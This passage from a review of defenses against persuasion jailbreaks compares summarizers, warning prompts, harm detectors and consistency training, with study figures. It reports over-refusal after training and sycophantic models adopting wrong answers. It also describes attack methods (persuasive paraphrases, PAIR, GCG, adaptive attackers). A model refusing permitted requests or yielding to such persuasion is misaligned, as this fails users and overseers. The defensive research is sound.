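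Chen and colleagues tested this on four older open models against six attacks. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), fell from between 1.55 and 4.34 without a defense to between 1.03 and 1.27 with it. On the three models where they compared side effects in detail, the quality of answers to harmless requests fell by 0.07 to 0.27 points out of 5, and the time per token rose by 4% to 32%. Rephrasing reduced quality more and added more time on all three.

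The wording of the check affected the results. On one model, "Can I" worked well, but a more roundabout opening that asked for an explanation made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. An opening that mentioned feeling sad made it handle harmless requests worse. Since a few words of framing can change the answer, there is good reason to extract the request with as little framing as possible.

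However, because the method of Chen and colleagues gives the model the original message, the model receives the whole persuasive message when the method misses the intent. When a summarizer replaces the message instead, the attack often fails even if the summary is wrong, because the model never receives the full request.

Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by running the model twice, once on the core request alone and once on the full message with the core request repeated before and after it. If the model refuses either version, or a classifier flags either answer as harmful, the user gets a refusal. On Vicuna, the success rates of four attacks fell from between 88% and 100% to 6% or less. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a cruder measure than using a judge model.

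Another option is for the model itself to state the request's intent before answering. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, compared asking models to do this with training them to. Their training data had 100 disguised harmful requests and, for most models, five times as many harmless ones. They tested the models on 100 other harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response its highest harm score.

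| PAIR attack success | No defense | Asked to state the intent | Trained to state the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Training helped on every model, although another automated attack still succeeded on 49% of requests to Qwen. Training also made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini less likely to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Models that were only asked to state the intent refused more of these harmless requests than before.

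Yeo and colleagues then added the intents written by the trained models to attack prompts that had already worked, and gave the combined prompts to untrained models. GPT-4.1 mini resisted nearly all of them and Llama resisted most, but Qwen improved little. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's weaker safety training. That may be part of the reason, but none of the plain requests had jailbroken Qwen. In this test Qwen still received the attack prompt, and adding a message's intent may be less effective than removing the rest of the message.

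None of these three studies used the list of 40 techniques or Cialdini's principles. PAIR comes closest because its prompts are readable English, but according to Zeng and colleagues they often rely on role-play and invented scenes. Other recent work also concentrates on disguise. The attacks in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) include translating the request into French and hiding it among poems and recipes. *SecurityLingua* (2025) deletes the least important tokens in a prompt, on the theory that jailbreaks hide their purpose behind noise. But the reasons a user gives in a persuasive prompt are often its most meaningful part, so this kind of filtering could leave them in.

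*IntentionReasoner* (2025) uses a guard model, trained on 163,000 examples, to sort requests by how safe they are and rewrite only some of them. This brought attack success close to zero while reducing false refusals. Rewriting selectively is a sensible way to limit the drawbacks of summarizing, since most users' requests don't need it, but the defense then depends on the guard model noticing which requests do.

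### When the core request is not enough

A perfect summarizer makes a model exactly as safe as it is on plain requests, which is very safe for the AdvBench requests that Zeng and colleagues used. But in the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, the plain request probably worked more often than four of the seven persuasive prompts, so summarizing those four could have made the models less safe.

Summaries also remove context that makes a request legitimate. A teacher might ask for a cigarette advertisement aimed at teenagers so that a class can analyze its tricks. Summarized, this becomes a request for help selling cigarettes to teenagers. Some developers accept this loss deliberately. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) instructs the model to identify the user's actual question and judge it regardless of framing, even if the framing is educational. This has some justification, since the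 user may be lying about being a teacher, but a summarizer that can't tell true claims from false ones can't remove only the false ones. Answering the original message after a safety check doesn't help the teacher either, because the check is run on the summary, which leaves out the class.

Harm that builds up over a conversation is harder still to catch. In a foot-in-the-door attempt, the last message may only ask for more detail, and a summary of that message alone would look harmless. The defense in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) therefore uses the whole conversation to assess the user's intent. It takes several votes and tries again if the result is close. Long inputs can cause a similar problem within a single message. Chen and colleagues split anything over 500 tokens into segments and extract the intents from each separately, so their method could miss a purpose that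 becomes clear only when two segments are read together.

Most of these tests involve attackers who don't know about the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) transforms prompts by a fixed rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, and it claims no protection against someone who knows the rule and designs prompts around it. The same limit applies to the summarizer tests by Zeng and colleagues, whose attack paraphraser could not learn which appeals survive a summary.

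## Instructing the model to resist and detecting the appeal

Developers can also keep the user's message intact and change how the model treats it. They can put a warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or run a separate detector that flags suspicious messages. The model still receives every detail, so the smoker who pastes in a diary can get a plan built around it.

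### Judging the appeal or the request

A user might praise the model's explanations and then ask for a plan to quit smoking. Judging the appeal means deciding whether the praise is flattery, while judging the request means deciding whether a plan to quit smoking is harmful, however the user asks for it.

Judging the request should transfer better to new techniques than detecting the appeal, because the harm in a request stays the same whichever appeal comes with it. A detector trained to spot flattery may miss an appeal based on a deadline, and people can always invent new appeals.

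Honest users often make appeals too. If one harmless message in ten cited an expert, and one message in 10,000 was a jailbreak that did so, a perfect detector of expert endorsement would flag about 1,000 harmless messages for every jailbreak. Detecting appeals is therefore of little use without also judging the request.

This argument assumes that a model or detector can still make out the request, even when a persuasive paraphrase has softened it.

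### One sentence in the system prompt

In early 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant and included a short warning, "you are not easily persuaded, and you know what is right and wrong". The table shows attack success rates without and with this warning, for persuasive paraphrases and for the two other attacks they had used to test their summarizers.

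| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive paraphrases | 92% → 30% | 94% → 12% | 92% → 38% |
| PAIR (a model keeps revising the prompt) | 30% → 14% | 42% → 0% | 54% → 14% |
| GCG (near-gibberish text) | 16% → 4% | 86% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

On both GPT models, though not on Llama 2, the sentence defended against persuasion better than the prompted summarizer did. It lowered the MT-Bench score only from 8.97 to 8.85. The fine-tuned summarizer cut the attacks' success rate on GPT-4 to 2% but lowered the score by more than two points. Zeng and colleagues preferred the sentence for GPT-3.5, where it gave slightly less protection but much better answers.

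The sentence doesn't mention any technique, so the defense wasn't tailored to any of the 40. On GPT-3.5, 44 of the 50 requests never got through, even after up to 400 attempts each across all 40 techniques. This is fairly good evidence that a general warning can work against many appeals at once. But on GPT-4, 19 requests got through, and Zeng and colleagues did not report which techniques succeeded.

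It is also unclear why the sentence worked. Zeng and colleagues did not test "not easily persuaded", which is about the appeal, separately from "what is right and wrong", which is about the request. They also tested only one wording, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, describes the effect of safety prompts as highly sensitive to exact wording.

The strict judge may also have made the warning look more effective than it was. In one published example, GPT-4 with the warning gave a safer answer that withheld the details, instead of its usual flat refusal. If the warning turned some 5s into 4s on the judge's harm scale, it would have lowered the success rate without stopping partial help.

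These models are from 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. In the scam test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4's safety prompt worked very well until the scammer added direct commands.

### Is every jailbreak a form of persuasion?

Zeng and colleagues boldly concluded from the results for PAIR and GCG that if a sentence about resisting persuasion also stops near-gibberish, all jailbreaks may work by persuading the model. GCG searches for a string that makes the model start its answer with something like "Sure", and they suggested that this string could be a persuasive message that models understand and people don't. A defense against persuasion might then protect against jailbreaks in general.

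But there is a simpler explanation for the GCG result. The program tunes its string to work in a particular context, so any change to the surrounding text might break it. An unrelated system prompt might have worked just as well. This is especially plausible for GPT-3.5, where the drop was largest. GCG needs access to a model's internal workings, so Zeng and colleagues had to build the strings on open models and reuse them on GPT-3.5. Strings transferred this way may be easy to disrupt.

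On Llama 2, where the strings could be built directly, the sentence reduced the number of successful requests from eight to two, but the sample is too small to settle the question. Results from the summarizers can't settle it either, because a summary would remove the string whether it was persuasive or merely fragile.

A better test would replace the warning with a neutral sentence of the same length. If GCG's success rate still dropped to zero, the warning's content would be irrelevant. Researchers could also rebuild GCG's strings with the warning in place. If the strings worked again, the model would have gained little resistance. Zeng and colleagues report neither test.

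Other evidence counts against the idea that all jailbreaks work by persuasion. The Claude models resisted persuasion but not all role-play, while GPT-4 gave way to persuasion but never to GCG, perhaps because OpenAI had already added protection against GCG. If all jailbreaks worked by persuasion, a model that resisted one kind should tend to resist the others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that just before a model answers, optimized strings dominate its processing far more than handwritten jailbreaks do, though the handwritten ones they tested were blunt commands, not persuasive paraphrases.

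The idea is more plausible for PAIR, because its prompts are readable. But even with PAIR, a model that has just been told it knows right from wrong may simply become more careful about everything. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. If "persuasion" means anything that changes a model's answer, then every jailbreak is persuasion, but that definition doesn't help developers predict which defense will work.

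### Warnings about misleading advice

In 2025, Tan and colleagues tested a longer warning on Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answered multiple-choice questions about general knowledge or safety. The researchers then spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. They used six techniques from the list of 40, and also tried just repeating the answer they were arguing for. The system prompt described the model as cautious and critical, and told it to accept correct information without being swayed by information that might be incorrect.

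| After three turns | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct safety answer | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| Gave up a correct knowledge answer | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Accepted a valid safety correction | 71.7% | 87.3% |
| Accepted a valid knowledge correction | 98.7% | 98.6% |

The warning prevented only 14% of the successful attempts to mislead the model on safety questions, and 2% on knowledge questions. With the warning, the model also accepted more valid corrections on safety questions than before. Tan and colleagues concluded that prompting alone was not enough, and got much larger gains from preference training.

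The warning may have failed partly because the model was responding to repetition rather than argument. Across the seven open models in the study, repeating the wrong answer without any argument overturned 76% of correct answers, about as many as the best persuasion technique. Telling a model to consider the evidence carefully also helps little if it couldn't answer the question correctly to begin with. Before any persuasion, Llama got only 37% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 72% of the safety questions, which may be why the warning helped more with safety.

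On the safety questions here, the model has to pick the safe option from a list, so the results don't directly measure refusals. Tan and colleagues also averaged the warning's results over all the techniques, which hides any differences between techniques.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared a warning with a system that judges the advice separately. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, worked as agents on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best online listing without falling for a scam, or picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Deliberately misleading advice from another model lowered their average success rate by 40.6 percentage points.

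Warning the agents that the advice could be helpful or manipulative recovered 18.1 of those points. The separate system recovered 36.4. It uses three calls to the model:

1. One call extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal) without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses an action as if there had been no advice.

The system then updates its trust in the adviser. It treats (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is the rating, as the likelihood that the adviser means well. It uses Bayes' rule to combine this with its current trust, then moves its trust part of the way toward the result. When the two actions differ, it follows the advice only if its trust is higher than the agent's estimated success rate without help.

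For example, suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the recommended action gets a rating of −0.6. The likelihood is 0.2, Bayes' rule also gives 0.2, and trust falls to 0.41. With a rating of 0.6, trust would rise to 0.59. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would ignore the advice in both cases, at least in a task with only one decision.

This may account for much of the system's protection. Without any defense, good advice raised success by 19.9 points, but the system removed 17.2 points of that gain. Agents using the system did about 4 points worse than unaided agents when the advice was bad and about 3 points better when it was good, so the advice made little difference either way. Robinson and colleagues also point out that their models did well enough alone to have little need for advice. The simple warning removed 15.6 points of the gain from good advice, nearly as much as the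 system did, but gave only half the protection.

A chatbot can't ignore its user in this way, because the user's message contains the request. The ratings the models gave when asked about the recommended actions are more relevant to jailbreaks. These averaged −0.47 under malicious advice and 0.54 under helpful advice. The models could usually tell that an action was bad, yet they often took it anyway. A model might similarly be able to recognize a harmful request and still grant it, in which case a separate check on the request would help.

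### Detectors that judge the request

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this inside language models. They examined internal activity at the end of the user's instruction and at the last token before the model's answer. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests produced similar activity whether or not the model refused them. Just before the answer, the activity depended on whether the model was about to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong.

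A detector called Latent Guard uses the harm signal. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model Qwen2, compared with only 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

Latent Guard was built from 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered, none of them chosen for their persuasion. The persuasion techniques were therefore new to it. Its score of 75% may mean that judging the request transfers to new techniques, but the test included only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

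In October 2026, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar ran a stricter test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They altered harmful and harmless requests using rewording, persuasive framing and jailbreak wrappers, and tried 38 detectors that read the internal activity of 15 open models. To compare each detector with the model's own refusals, they set its threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

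They confirmed that the harm signal at the end of the instruction was largely independent of the model's decision. But the signal failed under persuasive framing, and it caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused on its own. A simple classifier based only on which words and word pairs appear in a prompt ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard on every model.

The signal just before the answer did better, catching 44% of harmful requests versus 32% for the models' refusals. Some of that advantage came from replies in which the model had refused or hedged in words that the researchers' phrase-matching test missed. The signal also mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse, so an appeal that makes a model more willing to help will tend to weaken the signal too.

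Separate classifiers may share the problem. According to Mishra and colleagues, Karne (2026) found that guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones, probably because explicit wording makes harm easier for both the model and the detector to spot. The detector then adds the least protection against the softly worded requests that get past the model.

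Judging the request is still a better principle than detecting the appeal, because changing the appeal changes the wording a detector relies on but not the harm of the request. However, these results show that defenses based on this principle don't automatically transfer from one persuasion technique to another.

### Detectors that label the appeal

Other detectors start from a list of known techniques. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, built theirs from a contest in which 48 students tried to jailbreak an Italian model. They sorted the 1,364 conversations by technique, with persuasion as one of seven families alongside others such as role-play and disguised text. Persuasion has six categories on their list:

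- logic, evidence and numbers
- authority and social norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
- repeating an instruction
- urgency and scarcity
- manipulation and coercion

The students used persuasion in 250 conversations and succeeded in 36 of them, or 14.4%. When they used no technique, they succeeded in 6.4% of conversations. Many conversations combined several techniques, so the difference may not be due to persuasion alone.

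The researchers then had GPT-5 read the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and decide whether each was a jailbreak attempt. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of them without the list and 78.0% with it. With the list, it caught 13 attempts it had missed without it, but missed two it had caught. It missed 18 either way.

In another test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in use, and on average it found only 22% of the correct families without the list and 26% with it. The tasks differ somewhat, but GPT-5 was clearly much better at noticing an attempt than at naming the technique. It may have detected attempts more from the request or the user's general intent than from the appeal. If so, it could detect attempts that use new techniques better than its poor labeling suggests.

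The study can't confirm this, because Giarrusso and colleagues refined their list using the same contest and didn't hold out any techniques. They report detection accuracy by the attacker's goal, not by persuasion technique. All 91 conversations were real jailbreaks, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They argue that missed attacks are worse than false alarms, which is reasonable for the most dangerous requests but less so for a detector that checks every message.

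Results by technique are more detailed for detectors of general text, such as news articles and posts. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models identified 23 techniques in synthetic examples. It scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The table groups some of the techniques by how well the models detected them, with added examples about smoking.

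| Technique | Getting someone to quit smoking | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | The health agency says to stop | Good |
| Appeal to fear | Your lungs are already failing | Good |
| Flag-waving | Quit for your country | Good |
| Appeal to popularity | Everyone is quitting | Mixed |
| False dilemma | Quit today or die young | Mixed |
| Red herring | Asked if patches work, the persuader talks about litter | Poor |
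| Conversation killer | It is what it is, so just quit | Poor |
| Questioning reputation | The friend who defends smoking is a known liar | Poor |

The models often scored below 0.20 on the techniques marked "poor". Appeals to authority and fear usually contain recognizable words, such as the name of an agency or a disease. To spot a red herring, a model has to detect that the argument has changed the subject, which it can't do from a few keywords.

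Adding a description of each technique to the detector's instructions raised some scores and lowered others. Llama 3's score for "whataboutism" (answering criticism by pointing to someone else's faults) rose from 0.11 to 0.70, but Gemma 2's score for false dilemmas fell from 1.00 to 0.53.

These scores are a poor guide to how well models would detect jailbreaks. The list was designed for news and has no entries for flattery or returning a favor, which people are more likely to use in conversation. The models only had to label the rhetoric, but a jailbreak detector has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same appeal.

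### When a model spots the tactic

A model may recognize an appeal without any detector. Meincke and colleagues (2026) noticed that reasoning models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning before answering. When a prompt used the liking tactic, for example, one model wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up".

In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an interview with Dolan (2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance fell sharply when a model detected a tactic, and that some models responded that time pressure would not work on them. Less obvious cues still worked. The researchers had to make time pressure less conspicuous for newer models, and in the main study the scarcity prompts, which relied on time pressure, raised compliance from 54% to 63%.

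Neither account gives figures for how often models spotted a tactic or how often they complied after spotting it. Spotting a tactic may not have caused the refusals, since a model that would have refused anyway might mention flattery as one of its reasons. Recognition was also too rare or too weak to cancel the effect of liking, which still raised average compliance from 19% to 26%.

If recognizing an appeal does protect models, it will protect them best against obvious appeals. Meincke and colleagues expect persuaders to adapt by becoming subtler, as they do with people, and Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be surprising if the problem ever went away completely. Detectors and warnings that help a model notice appeals will also work less well against subtle ones, but a model can judge the request itself without noticing the appeal.

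Psychologists have studied similar defenses in people. Persuasion knowledge is what people learn about the tactics others use on them, and it helps them resist when they recognize one. In inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in the 1960s, people also practice resisting. They first learn that someone may try to persuade them, then see a weak version of the argument with a rebuttal. A smoker trying to quit might hear in advance that friends will say one cigarette does no harm, and why that is wrong. According to the theory, this builds resistance to stronger arguments. Volkova and colleagues expect it to help against new arguments too, which would be the human equivalent of transfer across techniques.

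None of these studies properly tests the effect of inoculation on refusals. Volkova and colleagues used models to rewrite manipulative text and measured features of the result, such as its emotional tone, but did not check whether anyone had become harder to persuade. Zeng and colleagues warned the model in a system prompt but gave it no weak argument or rebuttal. Meincke and colleagues observed models recognizing tactics but did not teach them to do so.

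A direct test would give a model weak examples of a few appeals and explain why each one fails to justify harmful help. Researchers would then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests that use other appeals, and check for over-refusal. For comparison, they would repeat the test with a neutral text of the same length in place of the examples and explanations.

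## Training models to hold firm

Training changes the model itself, so some protection remains when a summarizer makes a mistake or a detector misses an appeal. But training can also change behavior the developer wanted to keep.

Researchers have mainly tried preference training and consistency training. In preference training, the model sees two replies to the same message and learns to favor the better one. In consistency training, it learns to answer a request that is reworded or wrapped in other text the same way it already answers the plain request.

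### Learning from pairs of replies

The most common form of preference training is direct preference optimization, or DPO. To train a model against persuasion, developers:

1. collect conversations in which a user makes an appeal
2. pair the model's actual reply with a better one, often written by another model
3. compare how likely the model is to produce each reply with how likely a frozen copy of the original model is to produce it
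4. adjust the weights so that the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one

For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here *p* is the probability of a reply under the model in training, *p₀* is its probability under the frozen copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the better reply ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely lowers the loss to 0.49.

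The formula contains nothing about persuasion, so what the model learns depends entirely on the pairs. If the better reply in every pair holds firm, the model may learn never to change its answer.

### Standing firm and accepting corrections

Tan and colleagues tested for this problem with DuET-PD, the framework they also used to test a cautious system prompt. It has 1,300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional knowledge, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. They used half the questions for training and half for testing.

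GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the appeals, using logic, evidence, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, positive emotion and negative emotion. Each appeal followed a sentence stating which answer was supposedly correct. In a seventh condition, the user only repeated that sentence. After each of the three turns, the researchers asked the original question again, but left this check out of the conversation history so that it wouldn't affect later turns.

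GPT-4o-mini also wrote replies for the training data that politely refuted misleading appeals or accepted valid corrections. Each turn produced two preference pairs, one favoring the ideal reply over the model's own and the other favoring the correct option after that reply.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Resist-only training used only the misleading appeals, while balanced training added the valid corrections. Both rewarded correct answers given before any persuasion. The table shows the results after three turns, including those from a resist-only run on a fifth of the data.

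| Training | Gave up a correct safety answer | Accepted a safety correction | Gave up a correct knowledge answer | Accepted a knowledge correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Resist-only, all data | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 13.6% | 64.8% | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| Balanced, all data | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Resist-only training on all the data made the model almost impossible to mislead on safety questions, but also almost impossible to correct. Balanced training kept most of the resistance without making the model so hard to correct. It raised accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%.

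That increase came partly from the model giving up fewer correct answers and partly from it getting more questions right to begin with (89%, up from 72%). If initial accuracy had stayed at 72%, accuracy under persuasion would have reached about 62%. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on persuasive dialogues may improve safety more generally. But their training also rewarded correct first answers, and they did not test that reward alone, so the dialogues may not have caused the improvement.

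The case for balanced training is also weaker than the full-data results suggest. Resist-only training on 5,404 preference pairs did about as well as balanced training on 48,332, so a developer could apparently get a similar balance by stopping resist-only training early. Balanced training is harder to overdo, though. With two-fifths of the data, the resist-only model accepted 10.4% of valid safety corrections, while the balanced model accepted at least 70% at every data size. These percentages are rough because the trained models got only about 50 safety questions wrong and so had few answers to correct.

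Both kinds of training worked less well on knowledge questions, where the warning had also helped little. The balanced model still changed nearly three-quarters of its correct answers.

The experiment does not test transfer across techniques, because only the questions were split. The misleading dialogues produced 24,486 preference pairs, which is exactly 583 questions × 7 kinds of appeal × 6 pairs, so no technique was held out. As with the warning, Tan and colleagues report only averages over all seven conditions.

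The model may also have learned to distrust the sentence that opened every message. Before training, repeating that sentence alone was very persuasive, so learning to ignore it would have helped against all six techniques. Researchers could check this by leaving the sentence out of the test. Holding out both emotional appeals as well would require one more training run, which would take less than a day on the hardware that Tan and colleagues used.

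### Choosing a safe answer and refusing a request

A SALAD-Bench question asks about something risky and offers several answers, one of them safe. A mild example might ask for the fastest way to quit smoking and offer the answers "wear five nicotine patches at once" and "talk to a pharmacist." The persuader then argues for the patches.

A multiple-choice question already contains any harmful advice, and the model only has to name an option. In a jailbreak, the model writes the harmful content itself. It can also refuse, which is different from choosing the safest of several answers.

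A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. It might pick the pharmacist every time and still write dangerous instructions for a user who asks politely. Similarly, the agents that Robinson and colleagues tested often took actions they had rated as harmful.

In jailbreak defense, the closest equivalent of accepting a valid correction is helping with a request that sounds bad but is harmless. A model trained only to refuse might reject these requests as often as the resist-only model rejected valid corrections.

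### Matching the answer to the plain request

Consistency training works directly on refusals. Irpan and colleagues tested two forms of it in October 2025. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), was originally a defense against sycophancy. To use it against jailbreaks, developers:

1. find harmful requests that the model refuses when they are stated plainly
2. wrap each request in a jailbreak that gets the model to answer
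3. save the model's refusal of the plain request
4. train the model to give that refusal when it receives the wrapped request

If *y* is the saved refusal and *yₜ* is its token at position *t*, training reduces:

Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped request, earlier tokens of *y*)

The developer doesn't have to write ideal answers, and the refusals are in the model's own style. If the refusal policy changes, the developer can generate new refusals from the updated model.

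The method can only extend good behavior the model already has. Models sometimes complied with the plain requests that Meincke and colleagues used, and training a model to copy those answers would make it comply more consistently. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped.

The second form, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activity instead of its words:

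Loss = average of ‖h(wrapped request) − h₀(plain request)‖²

Here *h* is the activity in the model being trained and *h₀* is the activity in the original. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If someone puts a paragraph about a lung doctor before an unchanged question about quitting smoking, ACT can compare the whole question. A persuasive paraphrase usually rewords the question, so the two prompts may share only an end marker. ACT is therefore poorly suited to the attacks Zeng and colleagues studied, whereas BCT can use any plain request and its paraphrase.

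Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, on 830 to 1,330 examples each. The jailbreaks included role-play, extra text before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. The table shows results before and after BCT. The ClearHarm and WildguardTest columns show attack success, and the last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

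| Model | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 69.8% → 67.4% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 74.4% → 72.1% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 89.5% → 86.0% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
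| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 47.2% → 8.4% | 89.5% → 77.9% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

Gemini became very hard to jailbreak, but it also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The share it answered fell by 25 points, which is well beyond the margin of error even with only 105 requests. These requests are designed to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The training data contained no harmless requests to balance the refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would help. They also report that milder training settings caused less over-refusal but gave less protection.

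After ACT, Gemini answered 95.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked. DPO training used the refusal of the plain request as the better reply and the jailbroken answer as the worse one. It cut attack success about as much as BCT did. DPO caused more over-refusal than BCT on WildJailbreak, where the model answered only 63.8% of harmless requests, but less on XSTest.

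It is unclear whether this training also protects against persuasion. Irpan and colleagues give one score for familiar and new jailbreaks together, and they do not list the new ones or mention persuasion techniques among them. A low average could hide a serious weakness. If one ClearHarm prompt in 20 used an unfamiliar appeal and 58% of those prompts worked, they would account for the entire 2.9% attack success rate against Gemini.

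BCT removed a smaller share of successful attacks on WildguardTest than on ClearHarm for all five models. For Gemini, the reductions were 82% and 96%. WildguardTest contains jailbreak attempts, so its wording may have been less familiar to the models. Some of its requests may also be mild enough that the models grant them when asked plainly, and BCT cannot fix those.

### Learning from current replies

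BCT trains a model on saved refusals, which it may partly memorize. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own replies throughout training. Their method, OPCT, uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher:

1. The model in training receives the wrapped request and writes a reply.
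2. The teacher receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply.
3. Training makes a token less likely if the model favored it much more than the teacher did.
4. The updated model writes new replies, and the process repeats.

For each token, the difference is:

δₜ = log p(yₜ | wrapped request, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

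Suppose the model starts its reply to a wrapped request with "Sure" 60% of the time, while the teacher does so for the plain request 0.6% of the time. The log probabilities differ by log 100, or about 4.6, so training strongly lowers the probability of "Sure". BCT would instead train the model to reproduce one saved refusal, regardless of what the model would currently write.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, first with fixed jailbreaks. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and tested it on 83 others. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request and could revise its prompt based on the model's reply.

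| Model and attack | No defense | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, fixed | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 20B, fixed | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss 20B, adaptive | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The two methods looked about equally good until the attacker could adapt. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the gap. Its main text puts the success rates of adaptive attacks against the BCT-trained Qwen models at roughly 12% and 4%, which is lower than the appendix figures used in the table. OPCT did better on both models by either set of figures. Even so, zero successes in 83 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

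All the training jailbreaks were role-play or invented scenes, and the adaptive attacker started from examples in the same role-play style. It could have switched to flattery, deadlines or appeals to experts, but Han and colleagues did not record which techniques it used. Their results are encouraging about new requests and persistent attackers, but they don't show how well OPCT's protection transfers to a particular persuasion technique.

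They also don't show whether the models became too cautious. Han and colleagues say BCT made gpt-oss refuse harmless requests more often, but report no over-refusal rates for any of the jailbreak-trained models. They do report that after BCT, gpt-oss fell from 62.6% to 3.5% on a test of graduate-level science and from 90.6% to 6.8% on a mathematics test. A model this badly damaged could resist every attack simply because it no longer gives useful answers.

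With OPCT, gpt-oss kept most of its ability, scoring 57.6% and 88.4% on the same tests. But Qwen3 8B's science score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% and its mathematics score from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. Training the three models took about 16 hours with OPCT, compared with less than half an hour with BCT.

The over-refusal figures in the paper come from a separate experiment that used OPCT to train models to volunteer safety warnings. Llama 3.1 8B's score for answering harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two models scored at least as high as before. This suggests that OPCT need not cause severe over-refusal, but the experiment trained models to add warnings rather than to refuse jailbreaks.

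OPCT also reduced sycophancy. Across three models, the average rate of choosing a wrong answer that the user had suggested fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with OPCT, and to 11.2% with training on saved answers. Some of the suggestions appealed to authority. In one example, the user cited a leading expert for a wrong answer about the causes of lung cancer. The version of Qwen3 8B trained on saved answers recalled the relevant study and identified the correct answer, but gave the expert's answer. The OPCT version answered correctly. The training data also contained claims of authority, so the models were resisting a familiar technique on new questions.

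### When refusal training fails to spread

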